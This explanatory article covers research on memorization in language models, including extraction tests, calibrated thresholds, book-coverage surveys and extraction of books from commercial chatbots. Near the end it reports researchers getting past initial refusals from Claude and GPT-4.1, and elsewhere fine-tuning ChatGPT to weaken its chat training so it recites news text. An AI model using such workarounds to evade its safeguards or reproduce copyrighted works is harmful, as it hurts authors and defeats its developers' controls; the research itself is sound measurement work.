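# What memorized fragments reveal about how much of a language model is stored text and how much is learned

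## What it means for a model to store text or to learn from it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust its many internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts a large collection of documents well. The finished model can write sentences that appear in none of those documents, but it sometimes reproduces a passage from one of them word for word. Researchers say that the model has memorized such a passage. It is hard to study directly how much of what the weights hold is text from particular documents and how much is general knowledge shared by many documents, so researchers use memorized passages as evidence.

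*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta lets anyone download, the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. Each stretch of output became part of the prompt for the next, so after the first several pages the prompt consisted of the model's own earlier output. The researchers intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to predict that the document was over, and they inserted the next chapter heading instead. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting.

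A few characters cannot specify a novel, so the text came from the weights. The case reveals much less about the rest of the weights, since a 304-page novel is less than a megabyte of plain text, while 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes. The same procedure also does not reproduce every book in the training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe its use on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data too. The model wrote a plausible noir monologue that did not follow the book, but it named the book's hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The weights had evidently retained something of *Sandman Slim*, though not its text.

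### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its parameters to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate procedure called decoding then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

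Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Beam search, which produced the *Harry Potter* copy, follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable one it finds. The model's probabilities are the same under all three methods, so much recent work on memorization computes the probability the model gave to the text in question rather than relying on what it happened to output.

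Training sets these probabilities. At each position in the training documents, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over positions, and the training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps to lower it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further so that it answers in conversation.

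Memorization tests mostly use base models, which continue text, because they are easy to test. The researcher gives the model the opening tokens of a passage (the prefix) and tests it on the tokens that follow (the suffix). The distinction between base models and chatbots is not always clear. Lemley and Cooper point out that Llama 3.1 70B had some further training, so it is not strictly a base model, but it is not a chatbot either. In products such as ChatGPT, filters around the model can also block output that the model itself would produce.

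### From a probability to a code length

The probability of a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that comes before it:

P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so a long passage can be unlikely even when each token is likely. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each token gets 0.1, the passage has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too low for any feasible amount of sampling to be likely to produce it.

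Such numbers are easier to handle as code lengths. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the model, and the sender wants to transmit a passage in as few bits as possible. A good code gives short descriptions to probable texts and long ones to improbable texts. A text with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a text with probability 1/4 costs two, and in general

code length = −log₂ P = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

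Standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of this figure. The passage at 0.9 per token therefore takes about 7.6 bits to encode, and the passage at 0.1 per token takes about 166. With a model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any 50 tokens would take about 830 bits.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, gave Llama 1 13B the start of a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, which gives a low code length of 2.8 bits. The most probable continuation, at 14.8%, differed from the book by one punctuation mark. These probabilities are somewhat inflated because they allow only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, whereas a proper code length uses the full vocabulary. A test that used greedy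 decoding and required an exact match would have missed this sentence, although it is plainly in the model.

A passage's code length is the sum of its tokens' code lengths, so it is also possible to see which tokens account for most of it. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to each of 49 tokens and 0.001 to one other, the 49 take about 0.7 bits in total and the other takes about 10. Names, dates and numbers are often the tokens that are hard to predict.

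With logarithms to base 2, the training loss is the average code length per token. Training a model therefore shortens the code for the training documents, which can happen in two ways. The parameters can come to reflect regularities that many documents share, such as grammar or the usual order of events in a court report, which also shortens the code for unseen documents of the same kind. They can also come to reflect one particular document, which shortens the code for that document and hardly any other. Both lower the training loss, so we can't distinguish them from its value alone.

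The sum doesn't include the model. The 7.6 bits are enough only for a receiver who already has the weights, which must supply whatever the message omits.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Researchers long used "memorization" to mean several different things. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) separated four terms, and others now commonly refer to its distinctions.

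A model has *memorized* a piece of training data, on their definition, when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Reconstruction* is the act of obtaining the copy, by any means whatever, including means that nobody has yet invented. *Regurgitation* is narrower: the model generates a near-exact copy as output, whether or not the user was after one. *Extraction* is narrower still, and covers the cases where a user set out to get the copy and succeeded. Every extraction is thus a regurgitation, and every regurgitation implies memorization. The implications do not run backwards. (Lemley and Cooper reserve "regurgitation" for the unintended cases, so the word needs some care from one paper to the next.)

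Memorization happens during training and is a property of the finished weights. Regurgitation and extraction happen later, when somebody runs the model on a prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, with some reservations, to Google Books. Google's database holds complete scans, but the public site permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten, so no search will bring them up. Similarly, a failed extraction is weak evidence that a text is absent from the weights, since a longer prefix or a different decoding method may still bring it out.

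A model's output can resemble its training data without being memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with image models. Given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a slightly grainy version of one particular photograph from its training set, which is memorization. Another system, asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, generalized by producing a recognisable Vader in a scene that no training picture could have shown, though the image may still raise copyright questions.

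For text, this definition is incomplete, because a model may reproduce a passage exactly only because the passage was easy to predict. Any capable model will give a short code to fifty tokens that count upwards from 1,000, whether or not that sequence was in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count training text as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than general predictability explains. They estimate general predictability from matched controls, which are similar texts that cannot have been in the training data. For example, if a passage takes 7.6 bits to encode and comparable unseen passages take around 166, the difference of about 158 bits is evidence of memorization. If the unseen passages also take about 8 bits, the short code is not evidence of memorization.

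Researchers still define memorization in different ways. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions that require an exact match, definitions that accept a paraphrase, and counterfactual definitions, which measure how much a model's predictions for a text would change if that text had been left out of training. Two studies that each report a percentage of "memorized" data may well have counted different things.

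### Copies and patterns

In public debate, people make two broad, competing claims about a model's weights. The first is that the weights store copies of the training texts in some compressed or scattered form, and that the model's outputs are those texts, whole or recombined. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe models this way.

The rival claim is that a model learns patterns. On this view, training extracts "statistical correlations", as one company's court filing puts it, and the weights hold general knowledge of language and its subjects but no individual works. A recited passage would be a rare malfunction.

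The word "pattern" in the second claim distinguishes learning from storage less clearly than it seems to. As Cooper and Grimmelmann observe, a pattern can describe any text perfectly if it is detailed enough, and the pattern in the *Harry Potter* case is very detailed. The word "copy" in the first claim is also a problem, because it suggests a file at some address. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary text file, but Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who trained a model usually cannot say which of its weights hold what. Both claims are also about "the model" as a whole, while the evidence so far concerns one book at a time.

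### Three senses of "stored"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stored", which people apply to at least three things.

The simplest kind of storage is verbatim text, where the model holds a particular sequence of words, with at most trivial differences such as a comma. The sign of this is that the model gives that wording a very short code but doesn't shorten the code for similar passages by a comparable amount. Llama 3.1 70B stores *Harry Potter* in this sense.

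Models also hold isolated facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Paris is the capital of France. A model that knows this has retained a specific piece of information, but can express it in sentences that were not in its training data. No general rule could replace that information, because someone who understands what a capital city is still cannot work out the name of one. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) makes the point in terms of information theory. However well a model learns the rules, facts that do not follow from them still take up memory. The name of the hero in the *Sandman Slim* experiment appears to be such a fact.

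Tests designed to detect verbatim text are poor at detecting stored facts. Storing a fact reduces the number of bits needed to encode any sentence that states it, including new sentences, and most of that reduction comes from one or two tokens. If the control texts state the same fact, their encodings shrink by the same amount, and the comparison shows no difference. A model could therefore store many facts about particular people even if an audit found no recited passages.

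In a third, less familiar sense, a model may have narrow habits, which are parts that serve only a small range of inputs. The best-known example is arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms (2024)* traced how language models do sums and found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Individual neurons, the small computing units inside the network, respond to narrow conditions. One, for example, is tied to results between 4 and 6. Enough of these neurons together often produce the right answer.

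Merullo and colleagues found something similar when they removed the components of a language model's weights most associated with verbatim recitation. Recitation dropped, as intended, but the model also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Its logical reasoning held up, as did its ability to answer questions from a text supplied in the prompt. They infer from this that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised structures that few inputs use, even where the model never memorized the particular sum. Other explanations of the damage are possible.

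Habits of this kind fit neither of the two public claims very well. A neuron tied to results between 4 and 6 contains no training text, and it helps with sums that were absent from the training data. A comparison with matched controls would therefore count its effect as general predictability, even though the neuron is far from a general method for addition.

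## What a recovered passage proves about the weights

Researchers usually test whether a model has memorized a passage by prompting it with part of the passage and measuring how readily it produces the rest. Matched controls are one part of this procedure, which is called an extraction test. The choices researchers make at each step determine how much a successful extraction can prove.

### The steps of an extraction test

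The standard test for memorized text is discoverable extraction. Researchers take a 100-token passage from a document they know or suspect was in the training data, and give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The model then generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if those tokens exactly match its last 50, called the suffix. Google and Meta have reported memorization in their Gemini and Llama models this way.

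A test based on greedy decoding gives only a yes or no, which hides how likely the model is to produce the passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding followed the passage until the 87th token, where the correct token ranked second in probability, so the output diverged and the passage counted as a failure. In a hypothetical case, if a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.99 each, and gives the remaining token 0.45 while a rival token gets 0.5, greedy decoding will never produce the suffix, but random sampling will produce it more than a quarter of the time.

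Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which uses the probability of the whole suffix. They compute this probability without sampling, by running the model once over the true passage and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. Most studies allow only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, as in the *Gatsby* example, so a suffix with any token outside the top 40 gets a probability of zero.

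If the suffix has probability q, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A suffix with a probability of 1% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 attempts. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues expect this method to miss fewer memorized passages than greedy decoding.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that both methods underestimate memorization because they still require an exact match. The near-verbatim version of the test also accepts outputs that differ from the suffix by a few tokens. There are too many such outputs to add up all their probabilities, so researchers use a form of beam search to find the most likely ones and add up only those, which gives a lower bound on the total.

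The last step is to decide whether the probability is high enough to show memorization. Researchers have often skipped this step or treated it as a quick sanity check.

### Why a match alone proves nothing

A chatbot will repeat almost anything a user asks it to. If the user supplies the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and asks for it back, the output matches the book exactly, but it came from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, knowing it could not detect memorization. They used OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They asked it to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 entries written later. It repeated 70.1% of the training texts exactly and 70.6% of the new ones. Someone who tested only the training texts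 could have mistaken this repetition for a 70% extraction rate.

No serious study uses that prompt, but some use prompts that leak the answer less obviously. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models, after some extra training on one author's books, could reproduce up to 85–90% of another book. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, GPT-4o wrote a detailed plot summary, and the researchers asked the model under test 100 times to write the excerpt from that summary. They counted every run of five or more words in the outputs that also appeared anywhere in the book.

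Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. Five words are too few, since a phrase like "two cups on the table" can appear in any English prose. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied characters, events and distinctive words in the book's order. The researchers removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can reassemble a phrase from words scattered across the summary. They ran no controls, so we can't tell how much of the 85–90% is memorization. Cooper accepts that the same experiments also produced genuine extractions hundreds of words long.

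Another approach is to let a computer search for the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a measure called the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = tokens in the target text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized if the ratio of its length to the length of the prompt that produces it is above 1. This rules out prompts that say "repeat after me" and then give the whole text, because they are longer than the text. Schwarzschild (2024) argues in *Rethinking LLM memorization* that if a short prompt brings out a longer text, the text must be stored somehow in the weights. The team searches for short prompts, and the ones it finds are mostly gibberish. In its tests, famous quotations had high ratios, while random strings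 and news articles from after the training period did not compress into shorter prompts.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token sentence that Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had finished training the model. Llama 2 cannot have memorized Brunson's sentence, so a ratio above 1 does not prove memorization.

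This counterexample has limits. It is a single sentence with a ratio of only 1.05, and the prompt reuses several of Brunson's words. Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the criterion for success, because prompts that the released software marked as successful often failed when they ran them. They required an average probability of 0.9 per token, which for 23 tokens can mean a probability of only about 9% for the whole sentence. A more general reason to distrust the ratio is that it counts tokens, not bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits and a 22-token prompt about 330. A 23-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.1 takes only 76 bits to encode. A prompt can therefore be shorter than its target and still have room for the information needed to specify it.

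Schwarzschild mentions that, instead of 1, the threshold could be the compression that another language model achieves if it never trained on the text. That would compare the result with the text's general predictability, which the plain ratio does not do.

### A test with a known rate of false claims

Cooper and colleagues make that comparison with a single model and many texts. They run the same extraction procedure on matched controls and see how high these score. The score can be the suffix's probability or any other measure of how easily the model produces it. The controls must match the candidates (the passages under test) in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. For example, Wikipedia entries written after training ended are suitable controls for entries written before.

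They then apply a conformal test, which belongs to a family of statistical methods that use only the ranking of the scores and assume nothing about their distribution. With N controls, the p-value of a candidate is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

A low p-value means that hardly any unseen text reaches the candidate's score. The researchers decide in advance how often they are willing to make a false claim. With 5,000 controls and an accepted rate of 0.1%, a candidate passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1%. To do so, its score must exceed the threshold, which is the fifth-highest control score.

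If the candidate is unseen text of the same kind as the controls, its score is drawn from the same pool as theirs, so it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five and produces a false claim is therefore 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Ties can only lower this chance.

The same argument covers "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. The controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold so that nothing passes. This also happens with easily predictable text or a prompt that leaks its answer, provided the controls get the same treatment.

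However, the guarantee holds only on average across sets of controls. For 95% of sets of 5,000 controls, the true rate of false claims would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time, so researchers who tested 5,000 unseen passages at this level should expect about five false claims. With only 500 controls, they could make no claims at the 0.1% level, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/501.

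If the controls are less predictable than the candidates, the threshold will be too low, and the test will wrongly classify ordinary predictable text as memorized. Training text among the controls will make the threshold too high, so the test will miss memorized passages, but this won't lead to false claims of memorization.

The conformal test is a form of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The strongest older methods compare the model with many others, only some of which were trained on the text. The conformal test needs no extra training, but it depends on finding good controls.

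### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They used a 50-token prefix for each passage and tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
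|---|---|---|
| Training passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed at the 0.1% level | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages memorized, after calibration | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model reproduced ten times as many short suffixes as long ones from its training data. But greedy decoding also reproduced short suffixes that the model had never seen, often enough to account for about 24% of the short suffixes that appeared memorized. The 0.04% false-positive rate for long suffixes comes from a single control that the model completed, and that control contained older text that was probably in the training data.

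The last two rows use the suffix's probability instead of whether greedy decoding reproduces it. The last row is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. The order of the two lengths is now reversed. Many 10-token continuations are close to certain for any model that has learned English and the format of an encyclopedia, so a candidate stands out only if its probability is above 0.95. With 50 tokens, about 90% of the controls had a probability of exactly zero, and the fifth-highest probability was 0.0000089, a code length of about 17 bits. Greedy decoding would often miss a suffix with a probability that low, but almost no unseen passage scores as high.

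Raw extraction rates for passages of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a higher rate can go with weaker evidence. After calibration, the test detects memorization in fewer than 3% of the passages at this strict level. A larger model does not always change this rate much. In a variant that sampled from the full vocabulary and used cleaner controls, the rate for 50-token suffixes was 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 3.68% for the 13-billion model and 3.70% for the 32-billion model.

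### Four whole books

To measure how much of one particular book a model has memorized, which a sample of passages can't show, Cooper and colleagues carried out what they call a census. They moved a 100-token window through the entire text in small steps and, at each position, computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability is above the threshold.

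The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection Meta used to train it. The control for each was a book by the same author, published after training ended. Two of the controls belong to the same series as the book being tested and share some of its characters.

*Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, is a new book, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has surely seen many times. The researchers searched the highest-scoring parts of each control for borrowed text like this, checked each case by hand and removed it. They then set the threshold at the highest score among the remaining passages, rounded up to the next power of ten.

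| Book in the training data | Control by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

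The thresholds correspond to code lengths of about 70 to 90 bits for 50 tokens, or less than two bits per token, so they are stricter than their low values suggest. That is the model's best result on any 50 tokens of the author's own prose in an unseen book. The model predicts passages covering more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* better than that. In *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, only one window scored above the threshold.

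These figures lack the guarantee of the conformal test. Neighboring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent draws, and each threshold depends on the highest score in one control book. Another novel by Dan Brown might well have reached 10⁻²⁰. The last column of the table shows that coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* falls only to 55.6% even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, so most of the result does not depend on the exact threshold. The evidence for the passages just above the original threshold is much weaker.

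### Memorized but out of reach

It would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish memorization from *extractable* memorization, which also requires that someone could realistically obtain the text. As an illustration, they set the limit at 100,000 queries per passage.

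Within that limit, sampling would recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, although 68.5% of the book counts as memorized. Allowing small differences in wording raises the recoverable share to 18.7%. Beam search sometimes works better than sampling. With roughly the computation needed for 20 samples, it recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, including some passages that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

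Code lengths help explain the gap between 12.3% and 68.5%. A passage that appears within 100,000 attempts has a code length of at most about 15 bits. A passage at the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* takes about 70 bits, so someone with the model would need about nine bytes of extra information to pick out the author's exact words from the other continuations the model could produce. The weights hold some information about such a passage, since the model predicts it better than comparable unseen prose, but not enough for the model to write it out unaided. Much of the 68.5% is therefore memorized in a weaker sense than *Harry Potter*, which the same model wrote out almost whole.

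### Texts that survive deletion

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which texts were absent from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that this is hard to determine. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these sequences.

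The researchers deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a model from scratch on the rest. It still completed about 40% of the sequences. They then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a certain number of consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

| What the researchers deleted | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|
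| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 40.1% |
| Anything that shared 20 consecutive tokens | 8.0% |
| Anything that shared 10 consecutive tokens | 2.6% |
| Anything that shared 5 consecutive tokens | 1.1% |

Some completions remained even after the strictest filter removed almost a third of the training data. Results were similar for models of other sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest still completed 48% of its sequences after exact copies were deleted.

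After Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies, the surviving sequences included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution and boilerplate from websites about surnames. They searched the training data for near-duplicates of six randomly chosen surviving sequences and found them for all six. The Sixth Amendment was still there with slightly different punctuation and capitalization. With the strictest filter, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns such as the alphabet, the ten times table and an alphabetical list of US states. The team found no case of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model composes a text that neither a near-copy nor an obvious pattern explains.

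They then produced the effect on purpose. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created as many as 2,000 corrupted versions of each text, for example by replacing every second token with a random one, and trained a model further on these. The versions with replaced tokens shared only short runs of consecutive tokens with the original, yet even a model with half a billion parameters learned from them to complete one of the originals word for word. Cutting the text into overlapping pieces of, for example, 25 or 100 tokens and padding them with random tokens left longer runs intact but worked much less well.

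Liu and colleagues conclude that a successful completion does not prove that the text was in the training data, if being in the data means sharing a long enough run of tokens with it. Cooper and colleagues reply that this is the wrong standard. They count a sequence as part of the training data if the data contains anything within a few token edits of it. By this definition, the slightly altered Sixth Amendment counts as training text, and a model that recites the amendment has memorized it. They add that if one procedure fails, that does not discredit another that uses proper controls.

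The reply succeeds against most of the 40%, and it is supported by Liu and colleagues, who describe the survivors with near-duplicates as de facto members of the training set. Matched controls also offer some protection against the patterns that survive the strictest filter, because an unseen alphabetical list would score as high as one from the training data. But this works only if the controls include enough such lists. The test limits false claims only for the kind of text the researchers sampled, so a times table could still wrongly pass if the controls were ordinary prose.

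The corrupted versions are harder to dismiss. A text in which every second token is random differs from the original by far more than a few edits, so by the reply's definition the original was never in the training data. Yet a model that completes the original has learned information specific to that text. A calibrated success therefore supports a claim about the weights more firmly than a claim about the training data. It shows that information about the wording reached the model during training, but not which document it came from, or that any one document contained the whole passage. The difference will usually be small outside the laboratory, as Liu and colleagues did not manage to create the effect with natural text. But it matters to an author who wants to know which copy of a work a developer used, or whether deleting that copy would stop the model from reciting the work.

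### What a failed test means

A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights. The test limits how often researchers claim memorization where there is none, but nothing limits how often it misses real cases. Researchers mostly accept this because they consider a false claim of memorization more harmful than a missed case.

A failure proves little about the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, all 5,000 candidates were in the training data, yet about 97% of them failed at the 0.1% level. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too. Llama 3.1 70B may still have learned something from that book, since the census tests only for wording.

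Chatbots rarely recite training data under standard extraction tests, but further training can expose text that those tests missed. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando, a co-author, gave ChatGPT extra training through OpenAI's public service, which weakened the training that makes it behave like a chatbot. The altered model produced passages of more than 50 tokens from *New York Times* articles. These passages were not from the new training data, so they must already have been in the weights when the standard tests failed to extract them.

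A passage can go from failing the test to passing it without any change to the model. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the end of training. Ten of these scored near the top and had raised the threshold. At the strictest possible level, a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, removing all 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%, and about 130 passages that had failed now passed.

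## How much of particular books models have stored

The census of four books applied calibrated thresholds to a single model. An earlier survey by Cooper and colleagues used one fixed threshold but covered 200 books and 14 models, so it shows much better how memorization varies from book to book. The researchers took the books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000. They drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, public-domain classics, a few academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

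### From almost nothing to nearly everything

The survey used the same sliding window and coverage measure as the census. Moving the window ten characters at a time produced roughly 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model gave its suffix a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

Ordinary predictability falls far short of that threshold. When the researchers ran the procedure on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel from 2025, no suffix reached even 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Because the threshold is so strict, the survey misses a lot. Its figure for Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* is 10.1%, compared with 68.5% in the census.

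The table gives coverage for eight of the books. Meta trained all its Llama models on Books3, while Alibaba has not disclosed whether it used the collection for Qwen.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
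| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.8% | 3.3% | 39.4% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *Gone Girl* | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the models have memorized little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized the most, and far more from the half of the sample that the researchers picked than from the half chosen at random. Its coverage exceeds 10% for 39 of the picked books but only two of the random ones, *The Alchemist* and *Slaughterhouse-Five*, both also famous. It exceeds 50% for 15 of the picked books and none of the random ones. For almost nine in ten of the random books, coverage is below 2%, and some of the text covered is copyright notices and similar boilerplate.

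Fame alone doesn't explain how much of a book a model has stored. *Gone Girl* and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* were huge bestsellers, yet Llama 3.1 70B covers only 2.1% and 1.2% of them. Coverage of the same book also differs between models. Llama 3.1 70B covers three-quarters of *Ulysses*, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, covers almost none of it.

### What exact matching leaves out

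The survey counted only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* also counted suffixes that differ from the book by up to five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. By this looser test, 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* were extractable from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 535 from the 13-billion model and 4,324 from the 70-billion model.

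Of the 4,324 passages, 1,606 qualify only because near matches count. For 1,289 of those, the exact wording had a probability of zero because at least one of the book's tokens was not among the 40 most probable. A test for exact matches would not distinguish them from text the model had never seen. The near matches for all 1,606 passages had an average combined probability of 8.6%, and for one passage it reached 86%. The differences from the book's wording are often trivial, such as a space after a dash, and may reflect the several editions of the novel in the training data.

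In the smallest model, 76 passages qualified through near matches alone, and that number grows 21-fold as the model grows tenfold. Much of that growth follows the growth in extractable passages of every kind, since the share that qualify through near matches alone rises only from about 32% to 37%.

The looser count also raises extraction rates for ordinary text, though they remain low. For OLMo 2 32B, the rate on a sample of Wikipedia passages from its training data rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. The rate stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text from after training ended, so the looser count alone does not explain the extra matches.

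### Books from commercial chatbots

All these measurements require the model's probabilities, which companies do not usually reveal for their commercial systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore had to work from the output alone. In August and September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. They supplied a short piece from the opening of each book, and the system generated all the text after that. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past the refusals.

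The output could run to the length of a novel, with gaps, repetitions and invented scenes, so they needed a score that would count copying but not resemblance. Their software first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in both the book and the output. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words in the final blocks divided by the number of words in the book.

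The score doesn't count the words in the gaps or passages that come out in the wrong order, so it tends to be too low. A model also can't easily raise it by imitating a book. GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones*, even though it wrote a scene in which a pale, gaunt figure steps out of the trees to face Ser Waymar, much as one does at the start of the book.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

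| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

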